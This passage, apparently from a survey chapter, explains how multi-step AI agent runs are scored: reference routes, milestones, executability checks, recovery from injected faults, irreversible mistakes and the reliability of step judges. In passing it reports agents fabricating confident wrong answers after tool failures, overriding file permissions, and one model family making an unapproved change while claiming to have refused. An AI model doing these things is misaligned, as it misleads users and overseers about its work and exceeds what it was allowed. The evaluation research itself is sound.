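Scorers can replay a run instead of listing every route in advance. *SO-Arena* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) does this for multi-step web tasks. It has a reference route for each task but also accepts a different order or a harmless detour if a replay shows that the model can still complete the task. Run B would pass this test, since all five necessary calls still work after the agent lists the calendars.

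Run A would score a surprisingly high 4/5, though, if credit stopped at the first step the agent couldn't undo, which was sending Dana the invitation. After searching the wrong week, the agent could still have searched the right one, and after moving the meeting to the wrong slot, it could have moved it again. This test measures whether success is still possible, so it can give credit for steps that weren't sensible.

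A third approach scores only the calls that change data. The scorer compares these writes with the reference in order and ignores calls that only read data. In the meeting task the writes are `move_event` and `send_invite`, so run B scores 2/2. An agent that already knows Dana's contact identifier and skips `search_contacts` also scores 2/2. The order of the writes matters because an invitation sent before the move would give Dana the old time, even though the final calendar would look right. Independent writes, such as booking a room and ordering lunch, shouldn't need a fixed order.

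Some evidence supports giving writes this special treatment. *SABER* (2025) analysed τ-bench runs by three models and found that deviations in state-changing calls were the decisive predictors of failure. For each additional deviation in the number of such calls, the odds of success were 55 to 92% lower on the airline tasks and 87 to 96% lower on the retail tasks. Part of this association comes from the scoring, because success on τ-bench depends largely on the final state of the database, which only writes can change.

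This rule is weak because the original mistake is often in a read. In run A, the rule marks `move_event` as the first error, although the agent correctly used the slot it had received. A developer who relied on this result would try to fix the wrong step.

### Milestones and minefields

Lu, Holleis and colleagues (2025), in *ToolSandbox*, replace the reference trajectory with milestones, which are events that must happen, and minefields, which are events that must not. In one of their tasks, a user wants to send a text message from a phone whose cellular service is off. There are four milestones:

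1. The phone's settings show that cellular service is on.
2. The agent searches for the contact with the right parameters, before or after the first milestone.
3. The agent calls the messaging tool with the right parameters, after the first two.
4. The message database contains the right text and phone number, after the third.

For each milestone, the scorer gives every turn a similarity score from 0 to 1. It then matches milestones to turns in the way that gives the highest average similarity without breaking the required order. The agent can try to send the message, learn from the error that the service is off, turn it on and try again without losing credit. The researchers count turns separately, so a long detour doesn't lower the milestone score.

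Minefields work in the same way, but touching one removes the whole score. If $S_+$ is the average similarity to the milestones and $S_-$ is the similarity to the minefields, the score is

$$S=\begin{cases}S_+ & \text{if } S_-=0,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

In one task that involved the current time, the researchers withheld the tool that provides it. GPT-4 made up a time and passed it to a tool that calculates the difference between two times. That call was a minefield, so the run scored 0. A minefield is harsher than a first-error rule because it also cancels credit earned before the mistake.

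The meeting task could have four milestones. The agent searches for Dana and for a free slot in the week of 9 March, in either order. The calendar then shows the meeting with Dana on 10 March at 14:00, and finally Dana has an invitation for that time. Changing anybody else's meeting is a minefield. The table treats each milestone as either met or missed, and assumes that the list of references includes one for run B.

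| Scoring rule | Run A (wrong week) | Run B (extra call) | Run C (wrong person) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix score, one reference | 2/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 |
| Prefix score, best of several references | 2/5 | 6/6 | 0/5 |
| Credit until success is impossible | 4/5 | 5/5 | Depends on whether the agent can undo the damage |
| Writes only, in order | 0/2 | 2/2 | 0/2 |
| Final-state check | Fail | Pass | Fail |
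| Milestones and a minefield | 1/4 | 4/4 | 0 |

Every rule except the first gives run B full marks. Their scores for the failed runs differ much more. Without the minefield, run C would get 1/4 for searching the right week, the same score as run A. With it, run C, which rescheduled the wrong person's meeting, scores lower than run A, which chose the wrong week. That seems right.

Milestones can also penalize a valid route, as a single reference does, if they require a specific call when only its result matters. An agent that already knows Dana's identifier would miss the first milestone and score 3/4 for a perfect run. A milestone that describes the state of the calendar or the mailbox avoids this, but makes it harder to tell which call went wrong. Writing good milestones also takes a lot of work. Two experts created the 1,032 scenarios in *ToolSandbox*, and each checked the milestones and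 minefields in all of the other's scenarios by playing the part of the agent.

### When the route is part of the task

Sometimes the user or the organization cares how the agent reaches the result. Anthropic allows for this despite its general advice. Its sample evaluation for a customer-support agent checks that the refund went through and also requires calls that verify the customer's identity, limit the refund to $100 and send a confirmation. An agent that skipped the identity check could still leave the same refund in the database.

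A list of required calls isn't always enough, because some calls, such as an identity check before a refund, only help if they come in the right order. Sierra describes a banking task in which the agent has to freeze a card, open a dispute and issue a temporary credit in the correct order. But the benchmark measures success by whether the agent made the right updates to the database, so an agent that issued the credit first could end in the same state and pass, unless the tools enforce the order or the database records it.

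Im's results suggest that final-state checks are a poor measure of whether agents follow rules. The human labels included a separate verdict on whether each run complied with the company's policy. The benchmark's score agreed with this verdict in 65.3% of runs, while assuming that every run complied would have been right in 68.8%. The human verdicts were uncertain, since the two annotators often disagreed about compliance. But Im also cites Rabinovich and colleagues, who found that 8 to 17% of state-changing calls in the airline tasks broke the policy even though the final state was correct.

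The same applies when the user prescribes a method. If a scientist asks for a temperature map made with a particular algorithm, an agent that uses a different one hasn't done the task, even if its numbers fall within the scorer's tolerance, so the scorer has to check the call that ran the algorithm.

None of this requires a complete reference trajectory. Suppose the user's company requires Dana's agreement before anyone moves a meeting with her. The scorer needs one more rule, that the agent must ask Dana before calling `move_event`, and can leave the other calls as free as before. An agent that lists the calendars first still gets full marks. One that moves the meeting before asking Dana has broken the rule at `move_event`, so it makes sense to stop credit there, even if she agrees afterwards.

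But the agent has to know about the rule. Anthropic recommends that the task description make clear everything a grader checks. If neither the user nor the company's policy mentioned asking Dana, moving the meeting without her agreement isn't an error, even if the benchmark's author would have asked first.

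## Scoring how long a run stays executable, and whether it recovers

Reference trajectories and milestones require someone to decide in advance what a good run of each task contains. Rezaeian and colleagues find the first error without either. Their method, prefix executability, checks whether the environment would accept each call when the agent makes it. Run B gets 0/5 from a prefix score based on a reference trajectory but full marks here. Listing the calendars is a valid call, and so are the five calls that follow.

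### How the checker finds the first error

The checker is a conventional program that doesn't use a language model. It starts with the task's initial state and a list of the values available to the agent, such as the names and dates in the user's request. It then goes through the agent's calls in order and checks that:

1. the tool is available to the agent
2. the parameters fit the tool's schema and pass any further validation that the benchmark applies
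3. every value the call refers to exists, is up to date and has the right type
4. the agent has obtained the information it needs, and the tool's preconditions hold
5. the environment accepts the call.

In the meeting task, calling `move_event` with an event identifier that no earlier call returned would fail the third check. Sending a text message while the phone's cellular service is off would fail the fourth.

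After a valid call, the checker adds the result to the available values, updates the state and moves to the next call. At the first invalid call, it records the position and a single cause, then stops. The cause helps developers diagnose the problem but doesn't affect the score. The agent's run continues, so the scorer can still check whether the task succeeded.

A run with no tool calls counts as a single step, and that step is valid only if the benchmark allows the agent to complete the task without tools. An agent that does nothing therefore scores 0 on every task that requires tools.

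Rezaeian and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent that must remove a contact from a phone. The agent first calls the removal tool with the contact's phone number instead of the stored identifier. Both are text, so the parameter has the right type, but the number doesn't match any contact's identifier. The environment rejects the call and nothing changes. The agent then searches for the phone number, gets the identifier, and removes the contact.

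Let $V_j$ be 1 if call $j$ is valid and 0 otherwise. This run has $V=(0,1,1)$. A prefix is executable only if every call in it is valid, so the value for the first $k$ calls is

$$E_k=\prod_{j=1}^{k}V_j.$$

This gives $E=(0,0,0)$, because all three prefixes contain the rejected call. The run scores 0 for executability even though the agent completed the task. If the agent had searched first, it would have needed only two calls, both valid, and received full marks.

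### From valid calls to five measures

Let $T$ be the number of calls in a run. The first-error depth $F$ is the position of the first invalid call, or $T+1$ if every call is valid. The other four measures combine the results of many runs.

| Measure | Definition | Contribution of the contact-removal run |
|---|---|---|
| First-error depth | $F$ | 1 |
| Executability curve at depth $k$ | Share of all runs with $F>k$ | 0 at every depth |
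| Share of fully executable runs | Share of runs with $F=T+1$ | 0 |
| Normalized area | Average of $(F-1)/T$ | 0/3 |
| Recovery rate | Among runs with $F\le T$, the share that complete the task | One recovery |

The normalized area is a prefix score that divides by the length of the agent's own run, because there is no reference length to use. If the first invalid call is the fourth of six, the run scores 3/6.

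Final success splits exactly into uninterrupted and recovered runs. Let $q$ be the share of fully executable runs, $s$ the success rate among them, and $r$ the recovery rate. Then

$$P(\text{success})=qs+(1-q)r.$$

A high success rate can therefore come from runs without invalid calls, from frequent recoveries, or from a mixture of the two.

### Plans with and without a check

Rezaeian and colleagues used these measures to study whether planning helps agents, comparing four designs. The simplest is ReAct, a common design in which the model alternates between reasoning and calling tools. The second writes a plan first but doesn't have to follow it. The third gets the plan as an explicit guide during the run. The fourth adds to the third a language model that checks the plan before the agent makes any calls and can send it back for revision.

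The researchers tested each design with GPT-5.4, GPT-4.1 and Llama-4 Maverick. They used 200 multi-turn tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), 200 from *ToolSandbox*, and all 164 airline and retail tasks in the main set of τ³-bench, for a total of 6,768 runs. The table shows the BFCL results for GPT-5.4.

| Agent design | Fully executable runs, of 200 | Recovered after an invalid call | Normalized area | Final success |
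|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 139 | 0 of 61 | 0.83 | 0.61 |
| Optional plan | 156 | 0 of 44 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Unverified plan as a guide | 94 | 93 of 106 | 0.54 | 0.94 |
| Verified plan as a guide | 188 | 0 of 12 | 0.96 | 0.94 |

The last two designs have the same final success rate, 94%, but only 47% of the runs with unverified plans were fully executable, compared with 94% of the runs with verified plans. About half of the successes with unverified plans came after an invalid call.

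The two executability measures together show how early the failures came. Each fully executable run adds 1 to the total normalized area, so the rest comes from the other runs. For the unverified plans, the total is about $0.54\times200=108$. Subtracting the 94 fully executable runs leaves 14 for the other 106, an average of 0.13. The same calculation for ReAct gives 0.44. Agents with unverified plans tended to make their first invalid call near the start of the run, and in 23% of their runs the first call was invalid.

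Llama-4 Maverick produced the most extreme case. With unverified plans, only 10 of its 200 BFCL runs were fully executable. All 10 succeeded, and so did 138 of the other 190. Final success was therefore

$$0.05\times1+0.95\times\frac{138}{190}=0.74,$$

and 138 of the 148 successful runs, or 93%, contained an earlier invalid call. With verified plans, 175 of the runs were fully executable, but final success rose only to 0.79.

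The same Llama model recovered in 73% of the runs that went wrong with an unverified plan but in only about 1 of 126 with plain ReAct, so the recovery rate shouldn't be read as a measure of a model's ability to recover. The two designs probably led to different mistakes, and those caused by the unverified plans may have been much easier to repair. The rate of 0 out of 12 for GPT-5.4 with verified plans is also weak evidence about that ability, since it covers only the few runs in which the check didn't prevent an invalid call.

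The advantage of verification didn't carry over to τ³-bench. With GPT-5.4, 93% of runs were fully executable with either verified or unverified plans, compared with 95% for ReAct, which had no plan. GPT-5.4 had little room to improve, but Llama-4 Maverick had plenty, and 51% of its runs were fully executable with verified plans, compared with 60% with unverified ones.

In a second experiment on the same tasks, Rezaeian and colleagues gave the agents identical initial plans and varied the method of checking them. None of the variants clearly changed executability. The most thorough one, in which GPT-5.4 could examine up to five versions of a plan, raised the share of fully executable runs by 0.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.8 to 3.0. It also used about 41,000 more tokens and three more minutes per task. The researchers suggest that plans go out of date in τ³-bench as the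 simulated user responds and the state changes, but they haven't tested this.

### Executable runs that fail the task

Run A is fully executable even though it puts the meeting in the wrong week. Run C is also fully executable, provided that Diana is in the address book and has a meeting to move. The checker cannot detect that the user meant a different week or a different person.

Many real runs are fully executable but still fail the task. On ToolSandbox, 94% of GPT-5.4's runs with verified plans were fully executable, but about a third of these failed. On τ³-bench, more than half of the model's fully executable ReAct runs failed. Rezaeian and colleagues acknowledge that executability doesn't guarantee that a run is correct or safe.

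Like other prefix scores that divide by the length of the agent's run, the normalized area gives full marks to an agent that makes one valid call and stops. Adding unneeded valid calls before an error also raises the score. An agent that makes one valid call, then an invalid one, and stops gets 1/2. If it also lists the calendars nine times between those two calls, it gets 10/11.

Early stopping may well have affected some published scores. With unverified plans on τ³-bench, 99 of Llama-4 Maverick's 164 runs were fully executable. The average first-error depth implies that these runs averaged fewer than three calls each. Only about a quarter of them succeeded, so in many of them the agent probably stopped too soon to make a mistake.

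The executability curve has the opposite problem. It falls when a run ends, even if the agent finished the task successfully. If $n_k$ of $N$ runs have at least $k$ calls, the curve at depth $k$ is

$$\frac{n_k}{N}\times(\text{share of those } n_k \text{ runs whose first } k \text{ calls are valid}).$$

For GPT-5.4 with verified plans on *ToolSandbox*, the curve drops from 0.95 at the second call to 0.69 at the third, a loss of about 52 of the 200 runs. Only 13 runs ever contained an invalid call, so most of the 52 ended after two calls without one. Plotting the second factor separately would avoid confusing runs that ended with runs that made an invalid call.

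Finally, the checker does not measure harm. The rejected attempt to remove a contact changed nothing, yet the run lost all its credit for it. If the agent had supplied a valid identifier for the wrong person, the tool would have deleted that person's details, and the checker would have recorded no error. An invalid call can even be useful, as when one agent learned the spelling of "Front end" from an error message.

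### Measuring recovery with deliberate faults

The recovery rate compares agents on whatever mistakes they happen to make. Researchers can make the comparison fairer by making a tool fail at a chosen point and recording what the agent does next (fault injection). This tests recovery from tool failures, which may differ from recovery from the agent's own mistakes.

*Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of error by how the agent should respond. An agent should repeat the same call after a temporary error, change a parameter if that would fix the error, and stop and tell the user after an error such as a denied permission. Models often respond wrongly. After a temporary error, five of six open models repeated the call in at most 37% of cases.

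A recovery score should therefore sometimes reward giving up. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents ToolMaze, a benchmark that does this. It has 400 tasks with simulated tools and injects faults that are either open (an error message) or silent (a plausible but wrong result), and either temporary or permanent. An agent gets credit for retrying after a temporary fault, finding another route around a permanent one, or stopping when no route exists. The score covers only runs in which the agent met the fault. The table shows the average recovery rates for nine models whose instructions warned them that tools might fail.

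| Fault | Open | Silent |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary | 81% | 28% |
| Permanent | 38% | 18% |

Even with the warning, models recovered from only about a quarter of the temporary silent faults, although calling the same tool again would have given the right result. Among six open-weight models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of 18 percentage points in ordinary task success but only 5 points in recovery.

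*RITE* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) made a more controlled comparison. It gave ten recent models the same history of an e-commerce task up to a certain step, which contained either the correct value, a plausible wrong value (a silent error) or an open failure. The models then continued freely. Success rates were 72 to 83% with the correct value, 51 to 56% after an open failure, and 28 to 40% after a silent error. The silent errors did more damage than the open failures, but an executability checker would pass them because the wrong values fit the schema and the calls completed normally.

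Measuring the cost of a fault also requires a baseline. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, define fault robustness as

$$R_{\text{fault}}=\min\left(\frac{\text{accuracy with faults}}{\text{accuracy without faults}},\,1\right).$$

Dividing an agent's success rate with faults by its success rate without them separates the effect of the fault from the agent's ordinary failures. An agent that falls from 80% without faults to 40% with them scores 0.5, and so does one that falls from 20% to 10%.

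The baseline matters even more when a study compares individual runs. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) injected faults into 24 BFCL tasks and counted a run as recovered if it ended in the same state as a normal run by the same model. But two normal runs ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time.

| Condition | Ended in the same state as a normal run |
|---|---|
| No fault | 63.3% |
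| Timeout | 59.6% |
| Renamed parameter | 59.2% |
| Silent wrong value | 60.4% |
| Missing tool | 39.9% |

Compared with the first row, only the missing tool has a clear effect. Without that row, every fault would appear to prevent recovery in roughly 40% of runs or more. The small effect of silent errors seems to contradict the results from RITE, but Kraishan compared only the state of the environment, which doesn't change when an agent just repeats a wrong value to the user. RITE's tasks were also designed so that the right answer depended on the corrupted value.

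When an agent doesn't recover, how it fails also matters. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford put four agents through 2,100 runs with faults, using real files and databases. They separated wrong answers that the agent stated as fact from honest failures, in which it reported that the data was unavailable or gave no result.

| Agent | Correct | Honest failure | Wrong answer stated as fact |
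|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 67.6% | 26.9% | 5.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9% | 18.1% | 19.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 33.0% | 48.4% | 18.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.9% | 55.2% | 25.9% |

DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered about equally often, but Claude Haiku 4.5 gave more than three times as many confident wrong answers. This difference gives users good reason to prefer DeepSeek-V4, but it would barely show in the recovery rate alone.

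The type of fault also made a large difference. When a tool returned only part of the data, agents stated a wrong answer in 38% of runs. One agent added up the half of a table it had received and reported revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. When the operating system denied access to a file, wrong answers fell to 15% and honest failures rose to 78%.

Kaynar and colleagues also tested what happened when agents could change the file permissions themselves. DeepSeek-V4's rate of correct answers on these tasks rose from 10% to 82%. Changing the permissions deserves credit if the file was locked by accident, but overriding a deliberate restriction would be a new and more serious error.

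### Mistakes that an agent can't undo

Recovery deserves the most credit when the mistake had no lasting effect. The rejected contact removal added only one call, so a scorer that measures results has little reason to deduct for more than that call. Other mistakes have effects that no later call can undo.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for fully undoing an action: there is a complete record of the earlier state, the agent already has the authority to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change. In run A, the agent could have restored the meeting's old time before it sent the invitation, if it had kept a record of it. Once Dana has the invitation, the third condition fails. The agent can still send a correction, which *Task-State Governance* (2026) classes as compensation because it offsets the mistake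 without erasing it.

The next table applies this distinction to mistakes in the meeting task. The last column gives the result from a checker that tests only executability.

| Mistake | Can the agent undo it? | Verdict on the call |
|---|---|---|
| Calls `move_event` with Dana's contact identifier, and the calendar rejects it | Nothing to undo | Invalid |
| Moves the meeting to the wrong week, before anyone has seen the change | Yes, if it has the old time | Valid |
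| Sends Dana an invitation for the wrong week | No, but it can send a correction | Valid |

The checker marks only one call as an error, the one that did no harm. A better rule would let the agent continue with full credit after a harmless rejection, deduct a little for a mistake it fully undid, and record lasting effects separately.

Even an undo that appears successful can cause damage. In a test by Waghmare and Sufi, an agent edited a file, and a colleague then edited a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy brought back the original file exactly but erased the colleague's edit, while merging the versions preserved it. A final-state check that compares the file with its original version would score restoring above merging. Benchmarks in which only the agent changes the data would not reveal the difference.

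It can also be hard to tell whether an action is reversible. Waghmare and Sufi rated 536 tools on a five-level scale. When one of them later reviewed a sample with AI assistance, 75 of the 148 new ratings matched the originals, and most of the others were more severe. The disagreements were partly about who might have seen a change and who had the authority to reverse it. A scorer that gives different credit for reversible and irreversible mistakes needs explicit rules on both points.

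Timeouts are particularly awkward because a call that appears to have failed may have worked. If `send_invite` times out after the invitation has gone out, retrying could send Dana a second one. Xu (2026) studied this problem in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* by injecting crashes and duplicate requests into the software that carries out agents' calls. Simple versions of the software repeated a change in 117 of 200 cases. A fuller version never did. It gave each action a fixed identifier, so the receiving system could ignore duplicates, and checked that system's records after a crash.

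When Xu removed only the check, there were still no duplicates. But in all 100 crashes that came just after a change, the software could no longer determine whether the change had happened. To recover, the agent therefore needs to find out whether the first invitation arrived, as well as avoid sending a second. Rewarding every retry after a timeout would encourage the wrong behaviour for calls that change data, so the scorer should reward checking the mailbox first.

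Some actions are irreversible because of the rules around them. *No Task Fails Every Time* (Khurdi, 2026) gives the example of a technical change that needs a board's approval. An agent that makes the change without approval can reset the database field afterwards, but it has still broken the rule. The same would apply to an agent that moved the meeting before asking Dana, if the company required her agreement.

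Khurdi compares databases before and after each run to separate this kind of damage from safe failures, in which the agent doesn't complete the task but does no harm. One family of models made the unapproved change while stating that it had refused, so a scorer that read only the final answer would have recorded a safe refusal. Claude Opus 4.6 made the change in only 5 of 32 attempts, so a single-run test would have missed the problem 84% of the time.

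Rabanser and colleagues leave the severity of harm out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic damage in the other 1% would still have an excellent average. A recovery rate can hide severe harm in the same way if it counts a repaired typo and a deleted customer record as one failure each. For agents that can change data, evaluators should report the number of irreversible mistakes, counted over repeated runs of the same tasks, next to the recovery rate.

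## Who decides where the first error is

A first-error score depends on the accuracy of the verdicts on individual steps. Programs, people or language models give those verdicts, and all of them make mistakes. If a judge wrongly fails the first call of a flawless run, the first-error score drops to 0, while a step average loses credit for only one step.

Suppose a judge has a 2% chance of wrongly failing each correct step, independent of the other steps. A perfect agent then passes each step with probability $p=0.98$, and its expected prefix score over $m$ steps is, by the same formula as before, $p(1-p^m)/(m(1-p))$.

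The table gives the perfect agent's expected scores. Sixty steps is about the average length of a reference trajectory in TerraBench.

| Steps in the task | Step average | Prefix score | All-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| 20 | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| 60 | 0.98 | 0.57 | 0.30 |

If a judge wrongly fails 2% of a flawless agent's steps, the agent gets the same scores that a flawless judge would give an agent that got 2% of its steps wrong. The effect is worse if the false alarms aren't independent. A judge that fails every date in an unfamiliar format will give a score near 0 on every task that starts with such a date, and running more tasks won't correct this.

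A missed error raises the prefix score, because credit continues until the next step the judge fails. If the judge overlooks the wrong week in run A but fails the `move_event` call after it, the prefix score is 3/5 instead of 2/5. If the judge excuses that call as a consequential error and passes the invitation too, the run scores 5/5. In a step average, overlooking the wrong week adds credit for only that step.

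False alarms and missed errors can also cancel out, so an accurate average score is poor evidence that a judge can find errors. Suppose an agent gets 90% of its steps right, and a judge wrongly fails 2% of correct steps and misses 18% of errors. The judge passes $0.9\times0.98+0.1\times0.18=0.90$ of all steps, so the expected prefix score is exactly right. But in about 28% of twenty-step runs, the judge either puts the first error in the wrong place or is wrong about whether there is one.

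### AgentProcessBench

The practice of labelling first errors comes from research on mathematical reasoning. PRM800K contains correctness labels for about 800,000 steps in mathematical solutions, and ProcessBench tests whether models can find the earliest error in a solution.

*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) extended this work to agents that use tools. It contains 1,000 runs, in which five models each attempted the same 200 tasks. The tasks came from four benchmarks that cover question answering, web research, function calling and customer service. Human annotators labelled all 8,509 agent steps, where a step is one message from the agent, with or without a tool call.

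A correct step that advances the task is labeled +1, a wrong or harmful step −1, and a reasonable step that makes little difference 0. The 0 label also covers harmless exploration and calls that fail for outside reasons, such as a missing web page. The unnecessary `list_calendars` call in run B would probably get 0, so it wouldn't count as the first error.

The annotators had at least an undergraduate degree in computer science and a year's experience with language models. They completed a tutorial and passed a test before starting. Complicated tasks had proved hard to label consistently in pilot studies, so the researchers gave the annotators official solutions and suggested labels from three language models, and told them to check every step themselves.

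An error-propagation rule gives −1 to a mistake and to every later step that depends on it, until the agent explicitly corrects the mistake or moves on to an independent part of the task. In run A, the search for the wrong week, the move and the invitation would all get −1. In run C, where the agent searched for the wrong person, the search for a free slot would get +1 because it doesn't depend on the contact. Unlike a first-error rule, this one lets an agent earn credit again after it recovers.

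Two annotators labelled each run separately and agreed on 89.1% of steps. They then settled their differences by discussion. Their Cohen's κ was 0.767, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance, which here would have been about 53%.

The suggested labels may have influenced the annotators. To check, Fan and colleagues had a separate group label 100 of the runs without suggestions, and these labels matched the originals on 84.1% of steps. The researchers conclude that the suggestions mostly made the work easier. That seems reasonable, especially since the final labels matched each model's suggestions on only 67 to 72% of steps. However, mild influence could also explain the five-point drop.

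The propagation rule probably raises the agreement figure too. Once two annotators have agreed on an early mistake, the rule determines most of the labels after it, so the 89.1% doesn't show how often they chose the same first error.

### How well models find the first error

Fan and colleagues tested 20 language models as judges. Step accuracy is the share of steps on which the model's label matches the human label. First-error accuracy is the share of runs in which the model and the humans put the first −1 on the same step, or agree that there isn't one.

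| Judge | Step accuracy | First-error accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview, with reasoning | 81.6% | 65.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview, without reasoning | 78.3% | 55.0% |
| GPT-5.2-Chat | 74.8% | 61.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, with reasoning | 68.5% | 52.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 35.3% | 37.5% |

The best judge was wrong about the first error in a third of the runs. Step accuracy is also an unreliable way to choose a judge for a first-error rule. Gemini without reasoning labelled more steps correctly than GPT-5.2-Chat but was worse at finding the first error. On the function-calling tasks, it labelled 77.6% of steps correctly but got the first error right in 40.8% of runs.

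First-error accuracy can also make a weak judge look better than it is. A judge that never marks a step as wrong is correct on every run without an error, which may be why Llama's first-error accuracy is higher than its step accuracy.

The two strongest judges that the researchers examined in detail passed too many steps. They often labelled neutral steps as correct, which doesn't affect a first-error score, but they also passed wrong ones. Models overlooked small factual errors in long messages, slightly malformed calls, and unchanged repeats of a failed action. They also sometimes failed a correct step for breaking a rule that didn't exist.

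Long runs were harder to judge. On the longest quarter of runs in each dataset, step accuracy fell by 4 to 13 percentage points and first-error accuracy by 11 to 22.

The propagation rule seemed to help capable judges compare runs. In one experiment, judges chose the best of eight attempts at each web-research question. DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning chose a correct answer 64.2% of the time with the rule, compared with 50.9% when it judged each step independently. Gemini also did better with the rule (58.5% compared with 52.8%), but DeepSeek-V3.2 without reasoning did worse (49.1% compared with 52.8%). These percentages fit a test of 53 questions, so the differences amount to seven, three and two questions, and only the first is large enough to mean much.

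### People disagree about the place more than the result

People usually agree on whether a run succeeded. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), pairs of annotators agreed in 89 to 99% of runs, depending on the agent, about whether the agent had fully completed a computer task.

Finding the first error in a solution is much harder than telling whether it contains one. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) asked physicists to check language models' solutions to physics problems. In an early round with 18 solutions, pairs of physicists agreed 93% of the time on whether the final answer was correct and 86% of the time on whether the solution contained an error. They chose the same first wrong step only 43% of the time, or 64% if a difference of one step counts as agreement.

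*LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found similar disagreement about failed agent runs, which averaged 156 steps. Pairs of computer science students chose the same step as the origin of the failure 40.3% of the time, and chose steps more than 20 apart 38.1% of the time. In a 156-step run, a difference of 20 steps changes the prefix score by 0.13. The best automatic method matched the final human labels in 24.1% of runs.

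Some of this disagreement may arise because studies define the first error differently. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* uses the earliest false step, even if another step did more to cause the wrong answer. *LongRCA Bench* uses the earliest decisive error that the agent never repaired. *OpenClawBench* (2026) uses the earliest step at which intervening could have prevented the later problem. In *CodeTracer* (2026), annotators trace a failed software test back to the decision that set off the failure.

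Suppose an agent in the meeting task calls `list_events` with a mistyped identifier, gets an error, repeats the call correctly and then searches the wrong week. If labellers mark the earliest wrong step, the first error is the call with the mistyped identifier. The definition in *LongRCA Bench* excludes that call because the agent repaired it, so the first error is the search for the wrong week. Anyone publishing a first-error score therefore needs to state which definition the labellers used.

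Agreement can be good when runs are short and the judges are experts. In *Guideline-Grounded Evidence Accumulation for High-Stakes Agent Verification*, Zhang, Seedat and colleagues (2026) had three clinicians review 50 diagnoses by an agent, each with three to eight steps, and name the first step with a diagnostic error. Their κ for identifying errors was 0.78. But the clinicians also saw an automatic confidence score for every step, which they said helped them decide where to look. All three may have focused on the same steps because of these scores, so agreement could be lower without them.

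### Rubrics and specialized judges

A detailed rubric can make a judge's standards more consistent. The one in Sun, Wang and colleagues' *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) is for testing whether a model can choose the next one to three steps in a partly completed task. A language model checks each prediction for six types of error:

- misunderstanding the goal
- finishing too early
- breaking an explicit constraint
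- faulty logic, such as using data the agent doesn't have yet
- misusing a tool or its parameters
- inventing a tool or data.

A prediction with any of these errors fails. It also gets a separate grade for severity, which is 0.6 for one logic or tool-use error, 0.4 for finishing too early, 0.2 for misunderstanding the goal, breaking a constraint or inventing something, and 0 for several major errors.

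The search for 16 March in run A breaks the user's constraint on the week, so it should get 0.2. A judge that classifies it as a wrong parameter would give it 0.6. The prediction fails either way, so this kind of disagreement doesn't affect a first-error rule.

However, six checks also give a judge six chances to fail a correct step. If each check wrongly fails 0.5% of correct steps, independently of the others, together they fail about 3%. A perfect agent's expected prefix score over 20 steps is then 0.74.

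Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *What is Your Agent's GPA?*, divided the work of finding errors among several judges. Each judge was the language model Claude Sonnet 4, with instructions for one aspect of the run, such as tool choice, tool calls or logical consistency. They tested the judges on 59 runs by a research agent, in which people had marked 281 errors. Together, the judges caught 95% of the errors and located 86%. A single judge with general instructions caught at most 55% and located at most 49%.

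The individual judges varied a lot. The one for tool calls detected 97% of the errors in its area but cited the right step for only 41% of them. When people and judges scored whole runs on a three-level scale, they agreed 73% of the time on average, ranging from 36% for efficiency to 88% for logical consistency. The judges were fairly consistent when they scored the same runs five times. Krippendorff's α, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.63 for plan quality to 0.93 for efficiency.

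The most important missing number for a first-error rule is how often these judges mark a correct step as wrong. Jia and colleagues report precision, which usually reflects such false alarms, but their figures match a calculation that covers only the 281 known errors. In that calculation, a "false positive" is an error in another judge's area, so the judges could have marked many correct steps as wrong without changing the results.

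### Models trained to score steps

Developers can also train a model specifically to score steps, called a process reward model. *ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tests such models on 984 cases built from four tool-use benchmarks. Each case shows the history of a task, a correct next action and a plausible wrong one. The model has to pick the correct action, and random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

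The researchers produced the wrong actions in two ways. In some cases, they gave an agent the correct history and kept its next action if it differed from the reference. In others, they let the agent attempt the whole task. If it failed, a language model with access to the reference found the first wrong step and suggested a correction. Three other models then voted on whether the supposedly correct action was better. In a sample of 100 cases, people agreed with the result 96% of the time.

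| Model | GTA | ToolTalk | BFCL | ToolSandbox | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best model trained for tool use | 84.7% | 73.3% | 86.4% | 70.0% | 78.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91.5% | 93.0% | 45.9% | 70.0% | 75.1% |
| GPT-5 | 87.3% | 82.5% | 44.1% | 83.7% | 74.4% |

The specially trained model has the highest average, even though it has only 4 billion parameters and costs much less to run than the two general models. But it had trained on other cases from BFCL and ToolSandbox, and its lead comes entirely from BFCL. On GTA and ToolTalk, which were new to it, both general models scored higher. Four models trained to score steps in mathematics or web browsing averaged 49 to 53%, about the same as guessing.

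The general models' BFCL results are strange, because GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were two of the three models that vetted the cases. Perhaps many of the BFCL cases had split votes, or the models' answers depend heavily on how the question is phrased.

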